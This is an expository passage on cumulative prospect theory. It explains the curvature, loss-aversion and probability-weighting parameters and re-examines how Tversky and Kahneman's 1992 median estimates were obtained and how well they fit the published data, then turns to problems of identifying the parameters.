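# Estimating the parameters of prospect theory: curvature, loss aversion, probability weighting and the 1992 Tversky-Kahneman medians

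## What do the curvature, loss-aversion and weighting parameters measure?

Cumulative prospect theory is a mathematical description of how people choose between gambles. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992 as a revision of their earlier theory, and researchers in economics, psychology, medicine and other fields have since estimated its parameters from experimental choices. The curvature parameters measure how quickly the value of extra money diminishes, the loss-aversion parameter measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, and the weighting parameters measure how far the weight people give a probability departs from the probability itself. The theory is descriptive in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), so its parameters describe how people are disposed to choose, whether or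 not they ought to choose that way.

### From expected value to gains and losses

A gamble, often called a prospect or a lottery, is a list of money outcomes with their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of $100 (and otherwise nothing) has an expected value of $50. Most people would not pay $50 for it. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, use it to define attitudes to risk without any theory. By this definition, a person is risk averse if their certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk seeking if it is above, and risk neutral if the two are equal.

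The classical explanation of risk aversion goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff that hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. He proposed that the usefulness of money grows more slowly than its amount. Expected utility theory generalizes this idea by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the utility curve is concave (it flattens as wealth grows), the person is risk averse, and the curvature of that one function has to account for all of the person's attitudes to risk.

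Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, dropped two rules of expected utility theory. The first, which they called asset integration, attaches utility to a person's total wealth after the gamble. They instead attached value to gains and losses measured from a reference point, the outcome that the person counts as zero. In most experiments, researchers take the reference point to be the status quo, the money the person has before choosing. The second rule weights the utility of each outcome by its unaltered probability.

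An example from the economist Maurice Allais, which Fehr-Duda and Epper retell, shows why the second rule had to be abandoned. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 98% chance of $5 million. Under expected utility this means that u(1) is greater than 0.98 × u(5), where u(x) is the utility of $x million. Multiplying both sides by 0.01 preserves the inequality, so the same people should prefer a 1% chance of $1 million to a 0.98% chance of $5 million. But most people choose the 0.98% chance of $5 million. Because the amounts are the same in both choices, changing the shape of the utility curve cannot explain this pattern.

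### The value function

The value function v turns a gain or loss into subjective value. It is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the form that most later work has kept:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β measure curvature for gains and losses respectively, and a value of 1 means there is none. With α = 0.88, the figure Tversky and Kahneman reported, a gain of $200 is worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. With α = 0.5 it would be worth only 1.41 times as much. A β below 1 favours risk seeking, because a second $100 of loss hurts less than the first, which gives a person some reason to risk losing $200 in the hope of losing nothing.

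The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. It multiplies the value of every loss, and at λ = 1 there is no loss aversion. With the 1992 medians, α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. Only comparisons between these values are meaningful. The loss counts 2.25 times as much as the gain because the two exponents are equal. If they differ, the ratio of the loss's value to the gain's, ignoring sign, is λx^(β−α), which changes with the amount at stake, x, and with the currency used to measure it.

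Tversky and Kahneman note that, within their theory, the value function is a two-part power function if and only if certainty equivalents are proportional to the stakes. A person who values a 50% chance of $100 at $37 would then value a 50% chance of $1,000 at $370. This is a strong but convenient assumption. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) collected 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers and found a power function in 82% of them. Most of the rest used an exponential function.

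### From stated probabilities to decision weights

The weighting function w turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in the choice, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. This weight is not an estimate of the odds, since a person who believes that the chance is 5% may still give it a weight above 5%. Tversky and Kahneman allow separate functions for gains, w⁺, and losses, w⁻.

For a gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise, where both are gains and x is the larger, the value is

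V = w⁺(p)v(x) + [1 − w⁺(p)]v(y)

In other words the person is sure of at least y, and the chance of the extra has weight w⁺(p). If both outcomes are losses the formula is the same, with w⁻ in place of w⁺ and x standing for the larger loss. For a mixed gamble, with a gain x at probability p and a loss y at probability 1 − p, the value is

V = w⁺(p)v(x) + w⁻(1 − p)v(y)

Here the two weights come from different functions, and nothing forces them to add up to 1.

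Over 80% of the tasks in the studies that Imai and colleagues collected use gambles with two outcomes, so these formulas cover most of what experimenters do. The "cumulative" part of the theory matters when a gamble has more than two outcomes. The 1979 theory applied the weighting function to each outcome's probability separately, which made it possible for a person to prefer a gamble to another that was at least as good in every respect and better in some. The 1992 theory avoids this by transforming the probability of getting an outcome *or anything better*, and for losses the probability of an outcome or anything worse. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the roll of a die, in which an even number wins that many dollars and an odd number loses that many. The weight of the $6 prize is w⁺(1/6). The weight of the $4 prize is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), the transformed chance of winning at least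 $4 minus the transformed chance of winning more than $4. The weight of the $2 prize is w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). With the 1992 weighting function for gains, these weights are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, although each prize has a probability of 0.17. The familiar statement that people overweight small probabilities is therefore true in this theory only of small probabilities attached to extreme outcomes, which Fehr-Duda and Epper think many users of the theory have missed.

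### Three weighting functions

Nearly all published estimates use one of three formulas for w. The 1992 form is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ⁺ for gains and γ⁻ for losses. At γ = 1 it gives w(p) = p. As γ falls below 1 the curve bends into an inverse S, high for small probabilities, low for large ones and rather flat between. Tversky and Kahneman's figure for gains was 0.61. With that exponent, raising the chance of winning from 0 to 5% adds 0.13 to the weight and raising it from 95% to certainty adds 0.21, while the step from 20% to 25% adds only 0.03. They call this diminishing sensitivity: a change counts for less the further it lies from impossibility and from certainty. The value function has the same property with respect to the reference point.

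Tversky and Kahneman liked this form because it has one parameter and fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. But changing γ both bends the curve more or less and moves it up or down. The curve crosses the diagonal (the line w(p) = p) at about 0.34 when γ = 0.61 and at about 0.38 when γ = 0.69. No value of γ can therefore describe a person who is very insensitive to probability but optimistic about winning. Fehr-Duda and Epper add that below γ = 0.279 the function no longer rises throughout, so a better chance of winning could get a smaller weight.

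The linear-in-log-odds function gives each of these two properties its own parameter:

w(p) = δp^s / (δp^s + (1 − p)^s)

The name reflects the fact that the logarithm of w/(1 − w) is a linear function of the logarithm of p/(1 − p), with the sensitivity s as its slope and the logarithm of the elevation δ as its intercept. Lowering s below 1 pulls all weights towards the middle, and raising δ lifts the whole curve. At p = 0.5 the weight is δ/(1 + δ), whatever the value of s. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, fit this form to median data from 40 people and obtain s = 0.69 and δ = 0.77, which gives an even chance a weight of 0.44. A high δ means optimism for gains, where w gives the weight of the best outcome, and pessimism for losses, where w gives the weight of the worst.

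Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived the remaining form from axioms about preferences, taking as the main building block the reversal that Allais had noticed:

w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^s)

In Prelec's function, s again controls how curved the line is. With δ = 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of s, and its slope there is s. Prelec's function differs visibly from the linear-in-log-odds one only at extreme probabilities, which experiments seldom test, and Fehr-Duda and Epper found that the two fit about equally well. But δ has opposite effects in the two functions. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 increases the weight of a 50% chance from 0.50 to 0.55 in the linear-in-log-odds form and, with s = 0.65, reduces it from 0.45 to 0.39 in Prelec's.

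The notation differs between papers in other ways too. Tversky and Kahneman use γ for the exponent of their 1992 weighting function, while Imai and colleagues use it for sensitivity. Tversky and Kahneman use δ for the weighting exponent for losses, where most others use it for elevation. In Prelec's paper, α and β do not describe the value of money. Imai and colleagues also report curvature as 1 minus the exponent, so their 0.12 is equivalent to the 0.88 of the 1992 paper, and a *higher* number means more curvature. From here on, this report uses the letters in the table, whatever the original papers used.

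| Letter | What it measures | Value with no effect | 1992 median | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, β | Curvature exponents for gains and losses | 1 | 0.88, 0.88 | 1 − ρ in Imai and colleagues |
| λ | Loss aversion | 1 | 2.25 | λ almost everywhere |
| γ⁺, γ⁻ | Exponents of the 1992 weighting function | 1 | 0.61, 0.69 | γ and δ in Tversky and Kahneman |
| s | Sensitivity to probability | 1 | none | γ in Imai and colleagues; α in Prelec |
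| δ | Elevation of the weighting function | 1 | none | β in Prelec, where higher means a lower curve |

The exponent γ and the sensitivity s tend to take similar values, so Imai and colleagues analyse them together, but they are not interchangeable. Setting γ = 0.61 in the 1992 form gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, whereas s = 0.61 with δ = 1 gives it a weight of 0.50.

### What a 50% chance of $100 is worth

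The 1992 medians are the middle values among 25 graduate students whom Tversky and Kahneman fitted one at a time. Suppose that a person has exactly these parameters and faces a 50% chance of $100. The weight of the chance is w⁺(0.5) = 0.42. The value of the prize is 100^0.88 = 57.5. The gamble therefore has a value of 0.42 × 57.5, or about 24.2, and its certainty equivalent is the sum c for which c^0.88 = 24.2. That is about $37. (The students' own median answer for this gamble was $36.)

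The person is risk averse, since $37 is well below $50, and both curvature and probability weighting contribute. With the same curvature and no distortion of probability, the certainty equivalent would be $45. With the same weighting and no curvature, it would be $42. Many other pairs of parameters would also produce $37. An expected-utility maximiser with α = 0.70, who takes probabilities at face value, would also value the gamble at $37, as would someone with no curvature and γ⁺ = 0.53. Researchers need several carefully chosen gambles to tell these people apart.

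Loss aversion has no effect in the example. It also has none in a gamble with only losses, because λ multiplies both the value of the gamble and the value of the sure loss that matches it, and cancels. Fehr-Duda and Epper, who report a good deal of confusion on this, stress that λ matters only when the reference point lies strictly between the best and worst outcomes. An even chance to win or lose $100 meets this condition. The gain contributes 24.2, and the loss contributes −2.25 × 0.45 × 57.5, or about −58.8, where 0.45 is w⁻(0.5). The total is negative, so the person refuses. The prize would have to rise to about $274 to make the bet acceptable. The ratio of gain to loss at which the person accepts the coin toss is therefore about 2.74, higher than the λ of 2.25, because it also depends on the weighting functions and the curvature of v.

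### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory was built to capture what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. People are risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. The table compares the median certainty equivalents of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students with values calculated from the 1992 median parameters. Tversky and Wakker use the students' medians to illustrate the pattern.

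| Gamble | Expected value | Median answer | Calculated | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Risk seeking |

The rows for unlikely outcomes correspond to buying lottery tickets and insurance. A student who finds a 5% risk of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8 would pay up to $8 to avoid the risk, $3 more than the average loss. In the last row, the student would rather take the gamble than accept a sure loss of $90, even though the gamble loses $95 on average. Individually, 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern, so it is not an artefact of taking medians.

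Curvature alone cannot produce this pattern. If people weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning $100 would be 100 × p^(1/α). This is below the expected value at every probability when α is below 1, and above it at every probability when α is above 1, so no exponent gives risk seeking at 5% and risk aversion at 95%. The expected-utility maximiser of the last example, who was indistinguishable from the 1992 median person at 50%, would value the 5% chance at $1.42. Economists before prospect theory had tried utility curves with both concave and convex stretches, but Tversky and Wakker object that the fourfold pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, whereas a bend in the utility curve occurs at a particular amount of money.

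The weighting function does produce this pattern. Prelec traces it to the fact that w crosses the diagonal from above. Probabilities below the crossing point are overweighted, which makes long-shot gains more attractive and rare losses more frightening. Probabilities above it are underweighted, which makes gains less attractive and losses less frightening. The crossing point is nearer one third than one half, so an even chance is underweighted. The students valued an even chance of losing $100 at −$42, above its expected value of −$50, so they were mildly risk seeking there.

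However, overweighting alone does not guarantee the risk seeking for unlikely gains in the top row of the table, because the curvature of the value function works against it. At γ⁺ = 0.61, a 5% chance of $100 has a weight of 0.13, and the person is risk seeking only if α is above about 0.68. With α = 0.5, the same person would overweight the chance just as much but pay only $1.73 for it. The pattern may also fail at very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman warn that the weighting function is not well behaved near its endpoints, and that people may either greatly overweight a tiny chance or ignore it.

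## How did Tversky and Kahneman arrive at their 1992 median values?

The 1992 medians come from one experiment with 25 people. Tversky and Kahneman wanted detailed information about the shapes of the value and weighting functions. The parameter estimates take up only a few lines of their article. Richard Gonzalez and Amy Hayes ran the sessions and analysed the data.

### The gambles and the choice lists

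The participants were 13 women and 12 men, all graduate students at Stanford or Berkeley with no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and received $25 regardless of their choices.

The participants' main task was to value 56 two-outcome gambles, 28 with gains and 28 with the same amounts as losses. Fifteen of the gain gambles offered either nothing or a prize of $50 to $400, and the other thirteen guaranteed at least $50 or $100, with a chance of a larger amount. The probability of the larger amount ranged from 1% to 99%.

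Tversky and Kahneman inferred each student's certainty equivalents from choices instead of asking the student to name a price. For each gamble, the computer displayed a choice list, a table of choices between the gamble and a series of sure amounts. One of the article's examples is a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50. The screen showed this gamble, its expected value ($75) and seven sure amounts spaced logarithmically between the two outcomes. If the list included both outcomes, the amounts were roughly $150, $125, $104, $87, $72, $60 and $50. Suppose a student preferred sure amounts of $87 or more to the gamble, but preferred the gamble to $72 or less. A second list then offered seven evenly spaced amounts, from $54 (25% below the highest amount rejected) to $108 (25% above the lowest amount accepted), in steps of about $9. If the student now switched between $81 and $72, Tversky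 and Kahneman took the midpoint, about $77, as the certainty equivalent.

To keep choices consistent, the program showed the original problem again if a student accepted a sum lower than one they had just rejected. Tversky and Kahneman emphasize that their certainty equivalents come from observed choices, because people who state a minimum selling price for a gamble usually ask for more than their choices imply. The procedure still leaves a rounding error of up to about $4.50 either way in this example. Tversky and Kahneman also do not explain where the first list began for gambles that could pay nothing, although a logarithmic scale cannot start at zero.

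### The problems that carry λ

λ cancels out of any gamble that has only gains or only losses, so the 56 certainty equivalents can't be used to estimate it. The evidence on λ comes from eight other problems, all with 50-50 chances, in which the experimenters varied one amount, x, until the student found two options equally attractive.

In Problems 1 to 4 the student decided whether to accept an even chance of losing a fixed sum ($25, $50, $100 or $150) or winning x. The median student wanted $61, $101, $202 and $280 respectively. In Problems 5 and 6 the student compared two mixed gambles. For example, Problem 5 set an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 against an even chance of losing $50 or winning x, and the median x was $112. To put up with an extra $30 of possible loss, then, the median student wanted an extra $62 of possible gain. Tversky and Kahneman conclude from such ratios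 that people accept an even chance only if the gain is at least twice the loss, and that the loss-aversion coefficient is about 2. (In Problem 4 the ratio is slightly lower, at 1.87.)

Problems 7 and 8 contain no losses. Problem 7 is Problem 5 with $70 added to every outcome, so the student compares an even chance of $50 or $120 with an even chance of $20 or x. The student again gives up $30 on the worse outcome, but the median compensation drops from $62 to $29. This drop is the best evidence in the article that the reference point matters, because a theory that applies one utility curve to final amounts, with no special role for zero, cannot easily explain it. Tversky and Kahneman also took the small compensation as a sign that the value function for gains is only slightly curved.

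### The fit

Before estimating any parameters, Tversky and Kahneman checked whether a power function was a reasonable choice. For every gamble that paid either x or nothing, they divided the certainty equivalent by x and plotted the median of this ratio against the probability of x. If certainty equivalents are proportional to the stakes, as a power function implies, the points for large and small stakes should coincide, and they approximately did. For gains, the points for stakes of $200 and above tended to be slightly lower, so certainty equivalents grew more slowly than the stakes.

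Tversky and Kahneman then used nonlinear regression to estimate α, β, λ, γ⁺ and γ⁻ for each student separately, searching for the values that brought the theory's predictions as close as possible to the student's answers. They had up to 64 answers from each student, of which only the six to the mixed problems bear on λ. They do not say how they measured closeness, or how they combined the answers to the eight 50-50 problems with the certainty equivalents. They then took the median of each parameter separately across the 25 students. The parameters estimated from the median data were, they report, "essentially the same". In a note they compare their γ⁺ of 0.61 with 0.56, the mean estimate that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho had obtained for the same weighting function from several other studies of risky choice.

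Tversky and Kahneman were more cautious about these figures than many later users. They called the estimation of such a complex model "problematic". If the functions are unrestricted, there are too many parameters to estimate for each person. Researchers can reduce the number by assuming particular formulas, but then they cannot tell whether a good or bad fit is due to the theory or to the formulas. Tversky and Kahneman therefore concentrated on qualitative properties of the data and offered the parameters as a compact description. They treated the weighting functions for gains and losses as approximately identical, so they evidently did not attach much importance to the difference between 0.61 and 0.69. They also expected the theory to be inaccurate in detail, and suspected that decision weights depend on the number, spacing and size of the outcomes.

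Tversky and Kahneman report that the estimated weighting functions of all 25 students gave an even chance a weight below one half, for both gains and losses. They count this as evidence for prospect theory over the standard rank-dependent model, in which a weight below one half for gains implies a weight above one half for losses. But their weighting function gives an even chance a weight of 2 raised to the power −(γ + 1/γ − 1), and γ + 1/γ is at least 2 for any positive γ. The weight therefore cannot exceed one half, whatever the students chose, and it equals one half only when γ is 1. The median certainty equivalents are better evidence, since they were smaller than $50 in size for an even chance of losing $100 as well as for an even chance of winning it.

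### Noise, and no measure of spread

Six of the gambles appeared in more than one session, which made it possible to measure how consistently students answered. Across students, the correlation between the two certainty equivalents for the same gamble averaged 0.55. If the errors in the two sessions were independent, stable differences between students explain only a little over half of the variance in a single answer, and the rest is noise or changes of mind between days. Correlations between different gambles of the same type (unlikely gains, for instance) averaged 0.41, not much lower. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that individual choices were quite noisy, and that researchers have to combine answers to many problems before they can compare people.

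Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman’s (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*, also show the noise in the data. They prove that, with exponents no higher than 1 and apart from a few degenerate cases, the theory requires a person to be risk averse in all 17 gain gambles and risk seeking in all 17 loss gambles in which the larger amount had a probability of at least 50%. Six of the 25 students fit this pattern, and one of the others was risk seeking in just 58% of the choices about likely losses. Deviations like these are compatible with a theory that describes people's tendencies, but some of them will affect the parameters estimated by regression.

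The 1992 article gives no standard errors or ranges for its parameter estimates. With 25 people, it could have given a standard 95% confidence interval for each median by reporting the 8th and 18th values in order of size. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, point out that without this information readers cannot tell whether the λ of 2.25 differs significantly from 1. They also suspect that some of the individual estimates were wild, as often happens when researchers fit one person at a time, in which case the median alone could be a poor summary. They blame the later literature more than Tversky and Kahneman, whose methods they consider quite modern for the time. As of 2016 they knew of nobody who had repeated the experiment with paid choices and reported a full set of parameters with standard errors.

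### The case for hypothetical stakes

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, on the grounds that people with nothing at stake may not think hard or answer truthfully. Tversky and Kahneman paid a flat fee, arguing that in their experience with gambles of this type, tying payment to choices had made little difference. They cite an experiment by Camerer with several hundred participants, in which those who actually played a gamble gave essentially the same responses as those who did not, with the same reliability and in about the same time. They add that the differences found in other studies were too small to change any important qualitative conclusion, and that the main violations of expected utility theory, including loss aversion, had appeared both with and without real money.

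Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992), in *Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives*, addressed the objection that laboratory payments are too small to matter by running sessions in China, where the money they could offer was very large compared with living costs. In the condition with the highest payoffs, participants earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Each bet offered a stated chance of a prize and otherwise nothing, and participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. They then sold or played the bet depending on how their price compared with an "official" price that their answer did not influence, so overstating or understating the bet's worth could only hurt them.

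Even at the highest stakes, the average price for a 5% chance was three times its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman note that their own students' median answer for a 5% chance of $100 was also nearly three times the expected value. They conclude that real money is neither necessary nor sufficient to make people careful and truthful, though they agree that it could remove some careless errors.

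The Chinese experiment is strong evidence for the overvaluation of unlikely gains in the 1992 results, but weaker evidence for the numerical estimates. Kachelmeier and Shehata found that the level of the stakes had a statistically significant effect on risk preferences, and Tversky and Kahneman report that risk seeking was slightly more pronounced at the lower payoffs. The Chinese participants also showed little risk aversion for moderate and high probabilities, at which the 1992 students were clearly risk averse. Tversky and Kahneman plausibly attribute this to the use of selling prices, but the results of the two experiments still differ over most of the weighting function. Because the bets offered only gains, they could not test the parameters for losses or λ. Later evidence has made the general argument harder to sustain. According to *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs*, results that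 Holt and Laury published in 2002 suggest that hypothetical and low-stakes decisions are poor predictors of decisions at higher stakes.

### Checking the medians against the certainty equivalents

Tversky and Kahneman published the median answer to every problem, so we can compare those answers with the values calculated from their parameters. The two agree well for gambles with only gains or only losses. The $100 gambles compared earlier are typical, with calculated values within about $4 of the students' medians. Over all 56 gambles, the calculated value is within $5 of the median answer in 45.

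Two of the exceptions are gambles with a 10% chance of winning. For a $200 prize the parameters predict about $30, and the median answer was $20. For a $50 prize they predict about $7, and the median answer was $9. The students therefore valued the larger gamble at 10% of its prize and the smaller one at 18%. A power value function cannot produce this difference, because it makes each person's certainty equivalent the same fraction of the prize at both stakes (15% for someone with the median parameters), so the median answers would also be the same fraction of both prizes. Changing α or γ⁺ would only raise or lower both predictions together. The difference between 10% and 18% is the slight departure from proportionality that Tversky and Kahneman saw in their plot, and at low probabilities it amounts to as much as a third of the predicted value.

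### Checking the medians against the loss problems

The 1992 medians fit the answers to the 50-50 problems much less well. Regenwetter and colleagues compared the students' median answers with the amounts that the 1992 medians imply, and the first three columns of numbers in the table below follow their comparison. The last column adds a calculation of the λ that would reproduce the median answer if the other four parameters stayed at their 1992 values.

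| Problem | An even chance of ... | ... is as good as an even chance of | Median x | Ratio of extra gain to extra loss | x from the 1992 medians | λ that fits the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | −$25 or x | $61 | 2.44 | $69 | 2.03 |
| 2 | nothing | −$50 or x | $101 | 2.02 | $137 | 1.72 |
| 3 | nothing | −$100 or x | $202 | 2.02 | $274 | 1.72 |
| 4 | nothing | −$150 or x | $280 | 1.87 | $411 | 1.60 |
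| 5 | −$20 or $50 | −$50 or x | $112 | 2.07 | $132 | 1.73 |
| 6 | −$50 or $150 | −$125 or x | $301 | 2.01 | $357 | 1.66 |
| 7 | $50 or $120 | $20 or x | $149 | 0.97 | $169 | no effect |
| 8 | $100 or $300 | $25 or x | $401 | 1.35 | $429 | no effect |

A person with the median parameters would demand a gain of about $274 to accept the coin toss in Problem 3, but the median student wanted only $202. None of the six problems with losses implies a λ as high as 2.25. Problems 1 to 4 imply values from 1.6 to 2.0, and Problems 5 and 6 imply about 1.7.

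Two steps convert a ratio of 2.02 into a λ of 1.72. Because the value function is curved, a gain 2.02 times as large as the loss has only 2.02^0.88, or 1.86, times the value (before λ is applied to the loss). The weighting functions also give an even chance a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, which makes the loss count for more regardless of λ. Multiplying 1.86 by the ratio of these weights lowers it to 1.72. The article therefore contains two measures of loss aversion on different scales, the ratio of "about 2" that Tversky and Kahneman read off the raw answers and the coefficient of 2.25 from the regression. Converting the ratio to the coefficient's scale makes it smaller, which widens the gap between the two.

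The 1992 medians also overpredict compensation by $20 and $28 in Problems 7 and 8, where no loss is possible, so the disagreement is not confined to λ. Regenwetter and colleagues show that the median answers to these two problems conflict with the theory or with its reported parameters even if the other parameters vary.

In Problem 7, the worse outcome falls from $50 to $20 and the better one rises from $120 to x. The worse outcome has a weight of at least one half, because w⁺(0.5) cannot exceed one half. Because the value function is concave, the $30 between $20 and $50 also matters at least as much as $30 above $120. The increase must then be at least $30, so x must be at least $150. The median answer was $149, so at least half of the students gave an answer that the theory rules out.

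In Problem 8, an answer of $401 or less requires γ⁺ to be at least 0.621, whatever the value of α. If the median answer was $401, at least 13 of the 25 students had a γ⁺ that high. If the median γ⁺ was 0.61, at least 13 had a γ⁺ of 0.61 or lower. No student could be in both groups, so the two medians together would require at least 26 students.

The argument is logically sound, but the two contradictions involve very little money. A median answer $1 higher in Problem 7 would have been consistent with the theory, as would one about $2 higher in Problem 8, and both differences are well within the noise of the data. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that 0.621 does not look very different from 0.61 and that there is no ready-made statistical test for either discrepancy. The systematic overprediction in the table deserves more attention, because the calculated amount exceeds the median answer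 in all eight problems, by $131 in Problem 4.

### Why a set of medians may not describe the median answer

A gap of this kind may have a purely arithmetical cause. Each answer depends on several parameters, and the person with the median value of one parameter need not have the median value of another. The following table gives an invented example with three people, each of whom takes probabilities at face value and has a single exponent, α, for both gains and losses. Each is asked what gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, and answers $100 × λ^(1/α).

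| Person | α = β | λ | Gain demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.50 | $197 |
| B | 1.00 | 2.25 | $225 |
| C | 0.88 | 3.00 | $348 |
| Median of each column | 0.88 | 2.25 | $225 |

The median exponent is 0.88 and the median λ is 2.25. Someone with both would demand $251, but nobody in the group has both. The median demand is $225, from person B, who has no curvature. Each median is correct, but combining them overstates the median demand. With other invented people, it could just as easily understate it. Harrison and Swarthout make the same point about the 1992 figures, noting that the student with the median λ might have had any values for the other four parameters. There may have been no student whose values were all close to the five medians.

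Differences between students may not fully explain the gap in the loss problems. If the parameters estimated from the median data really were essentially the same as the medians of the individual estimates, then parameters fitted directly to the median answers missed the loss answers too, and there must be another cause. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the 1992 article gives no details of the fit to the median data. It does not say whether those data included the 50-50 problems or how much influence they had, so the cause cannot be determined from the published record.

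A new analysis of the students' answers could settle the question, but Imai and colleagues, who considered reanalysing individual data for their meta-analysis, report that many datasets, including the one from 1992, are no longer available. Researchers can still fit the theory to the published median answers, but they cannot recover the 25 individual sets of parameters from which Tversky and Kahneman took their medians, or find out how widely those sets varied.

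## How can curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion be told apart in choice data?

A choice between gambles depends on both the value function and the weighting function, so a researcher could not read the parameters directly from all 25 students' answers. Some sets of gambles cannot separate the two functions, no matter how many people answer or how carefully. Researchers therefore need to choose gambles that can separate them before choosing a statistical method.

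### One answer, many parameters

Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. With a power value function, its certainty equivalent c satisfies c^α = w(p)x^α, and so

c/x = w(p)^(1/α)

The experiment measures the left-hand side. Multiplying α by any positive number k and raising the weight to the power k leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Gambles with one nonzero outcome therefore determine v and w only up to a common power. Suppose a person values a 50% chance of $100 at $37. The table gives three of the infinitely many parameter pairs that fit this value, with each pair's prediction for a second gamble.

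| α | Weight of an even chance that fits the $37 | Predicted certainty equivalent of an even chance of $50 or $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | $68.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.42 | $70.30 |
| 0.44 | 0.65 | $80.10 |

The person in the top row has no curvature and is pessimistic about even chances. The person in the bottom row is optimistic about them, but has a value function that flattens so fast that the answer is still $37. Changing the prize does not distinguish the three people, since all of them would value an even chance of $1,000 at $370. Changing the probability does not distinguish them either, because a suitable weight at each probability can always make up for a change in α.

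The second gamble does separate them. Each person gives the better outcome the same weight as before, but curvature matters less because a power function is much straighter between $50 and $100 than between zero and $100. The optimist's certainty equivalent is now above the expected value of $75, while the other two people's certainty equivalents are still below it.

But the separation is uneven. The answers for α = 1 and α = 0.44 differ by almost $12, and those for α = 1 and α = 0.88 by less than $2. The sure amounts on the 1992 choice lists could be $9 apart, so a single answer could rule out the optimist but could not reveal curvature of the size Tversky and Kahneman reported. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* (2020) treats this as a general problem, in which some values of the prospect-theory parameters are easier to recover than others, and how well one parameter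 can be recovered depends on the others. It proposes calculating, for a given experimental design, how much the predicted choices change when a parameter changes.

Choosing a formula for w can hide the problem without solving it. The 1992 weighting function raised to a power is no longer a 1992 weighting function, so a regression on one-prize gambles would still return a single best α and γ⁺. The data would then determine only the ratios c/x, and the formula would decide how to divide them between curvature and weighting. Prelec's two-parameter function makes the difficulty visible, because for one-prize gambles it gives

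c/x = exp(−(δ/α)(−ln p)^s)

Here δ and α appear only as a ratio, so no number of such gambles can separate them. The 1992 data give some support to the estimate of 0.88 for α because 13 of the 28 gain gambles had a minimum payoff of $50 or $100.

### Why λ inherits every other error

λ adds a further requirement, because it cancels out unless a gamble has both a gain and a loss. *Theory as data compression* (2026) leaves λ out of its models of risky choice for this reason, as none of its gambles are mixed. If a person is just willing to accept an even chance of winning G or losing L, then

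λ = [w⁺(0.5)/w⁻(0.5)] × G^α/L^β

λ is calculated from all the other parameters, so any error in one of them carries over to λ. In 1992, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. With the 1992 weighting functions, that answer implies a λ of 1.87 if α and β are both 1, 1.72 if both are 0.88, and 1.32 if both are 0.5.

Unequal exponents cause more trouble because the estimate of λ then depends on the unit of money. If α is 0.88 and β is 0.95, the same answer implies a λ of 1.25. If the researcher records the amounts in cents instead of dollars, λ falls to 0.90, and a person who demands a gain twice as large as the loss appears to have no loss aversion. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020) explain in *All at Once!* that multiplying all amounts by μ multiplies the estimate of λ by μ^(α−β).

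Many researchers avoid this by assuming that α = β. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that 221 of 302 studies with a power value function did so, according to Balcombe and Fraser's *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* (2025). Balcombe and Fraser see no strong reason for the assumption except that it makes λ easier to interpret. They also attribute it to Tversky and Kahneman, who actually estimated the two exponents separately and found the same median for both. The assumption makes λ independent of the currency, but if a person's exponents differ, the estimate of λ will partly reflect that difference.

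### Least squares on certainty equivalents

Tversky and Kahneman's nonlinear regression belongs to the simplest family of methods. For a gamble between x and y, both gains or both losses, the researcher assumes that the observed certainty equivalent is

c = v⁻¹[w(p)(v(x) − v(y)) + v(y)] + e

where v⁻¹ converts a value back into money and e is a random error. Starting from trial values of the parameters, a computer calculates the certainty equivalent of every gamble, squares the differences from the person's answers and adds them up. It then adjusts the parameters until the sum is as small as possible.

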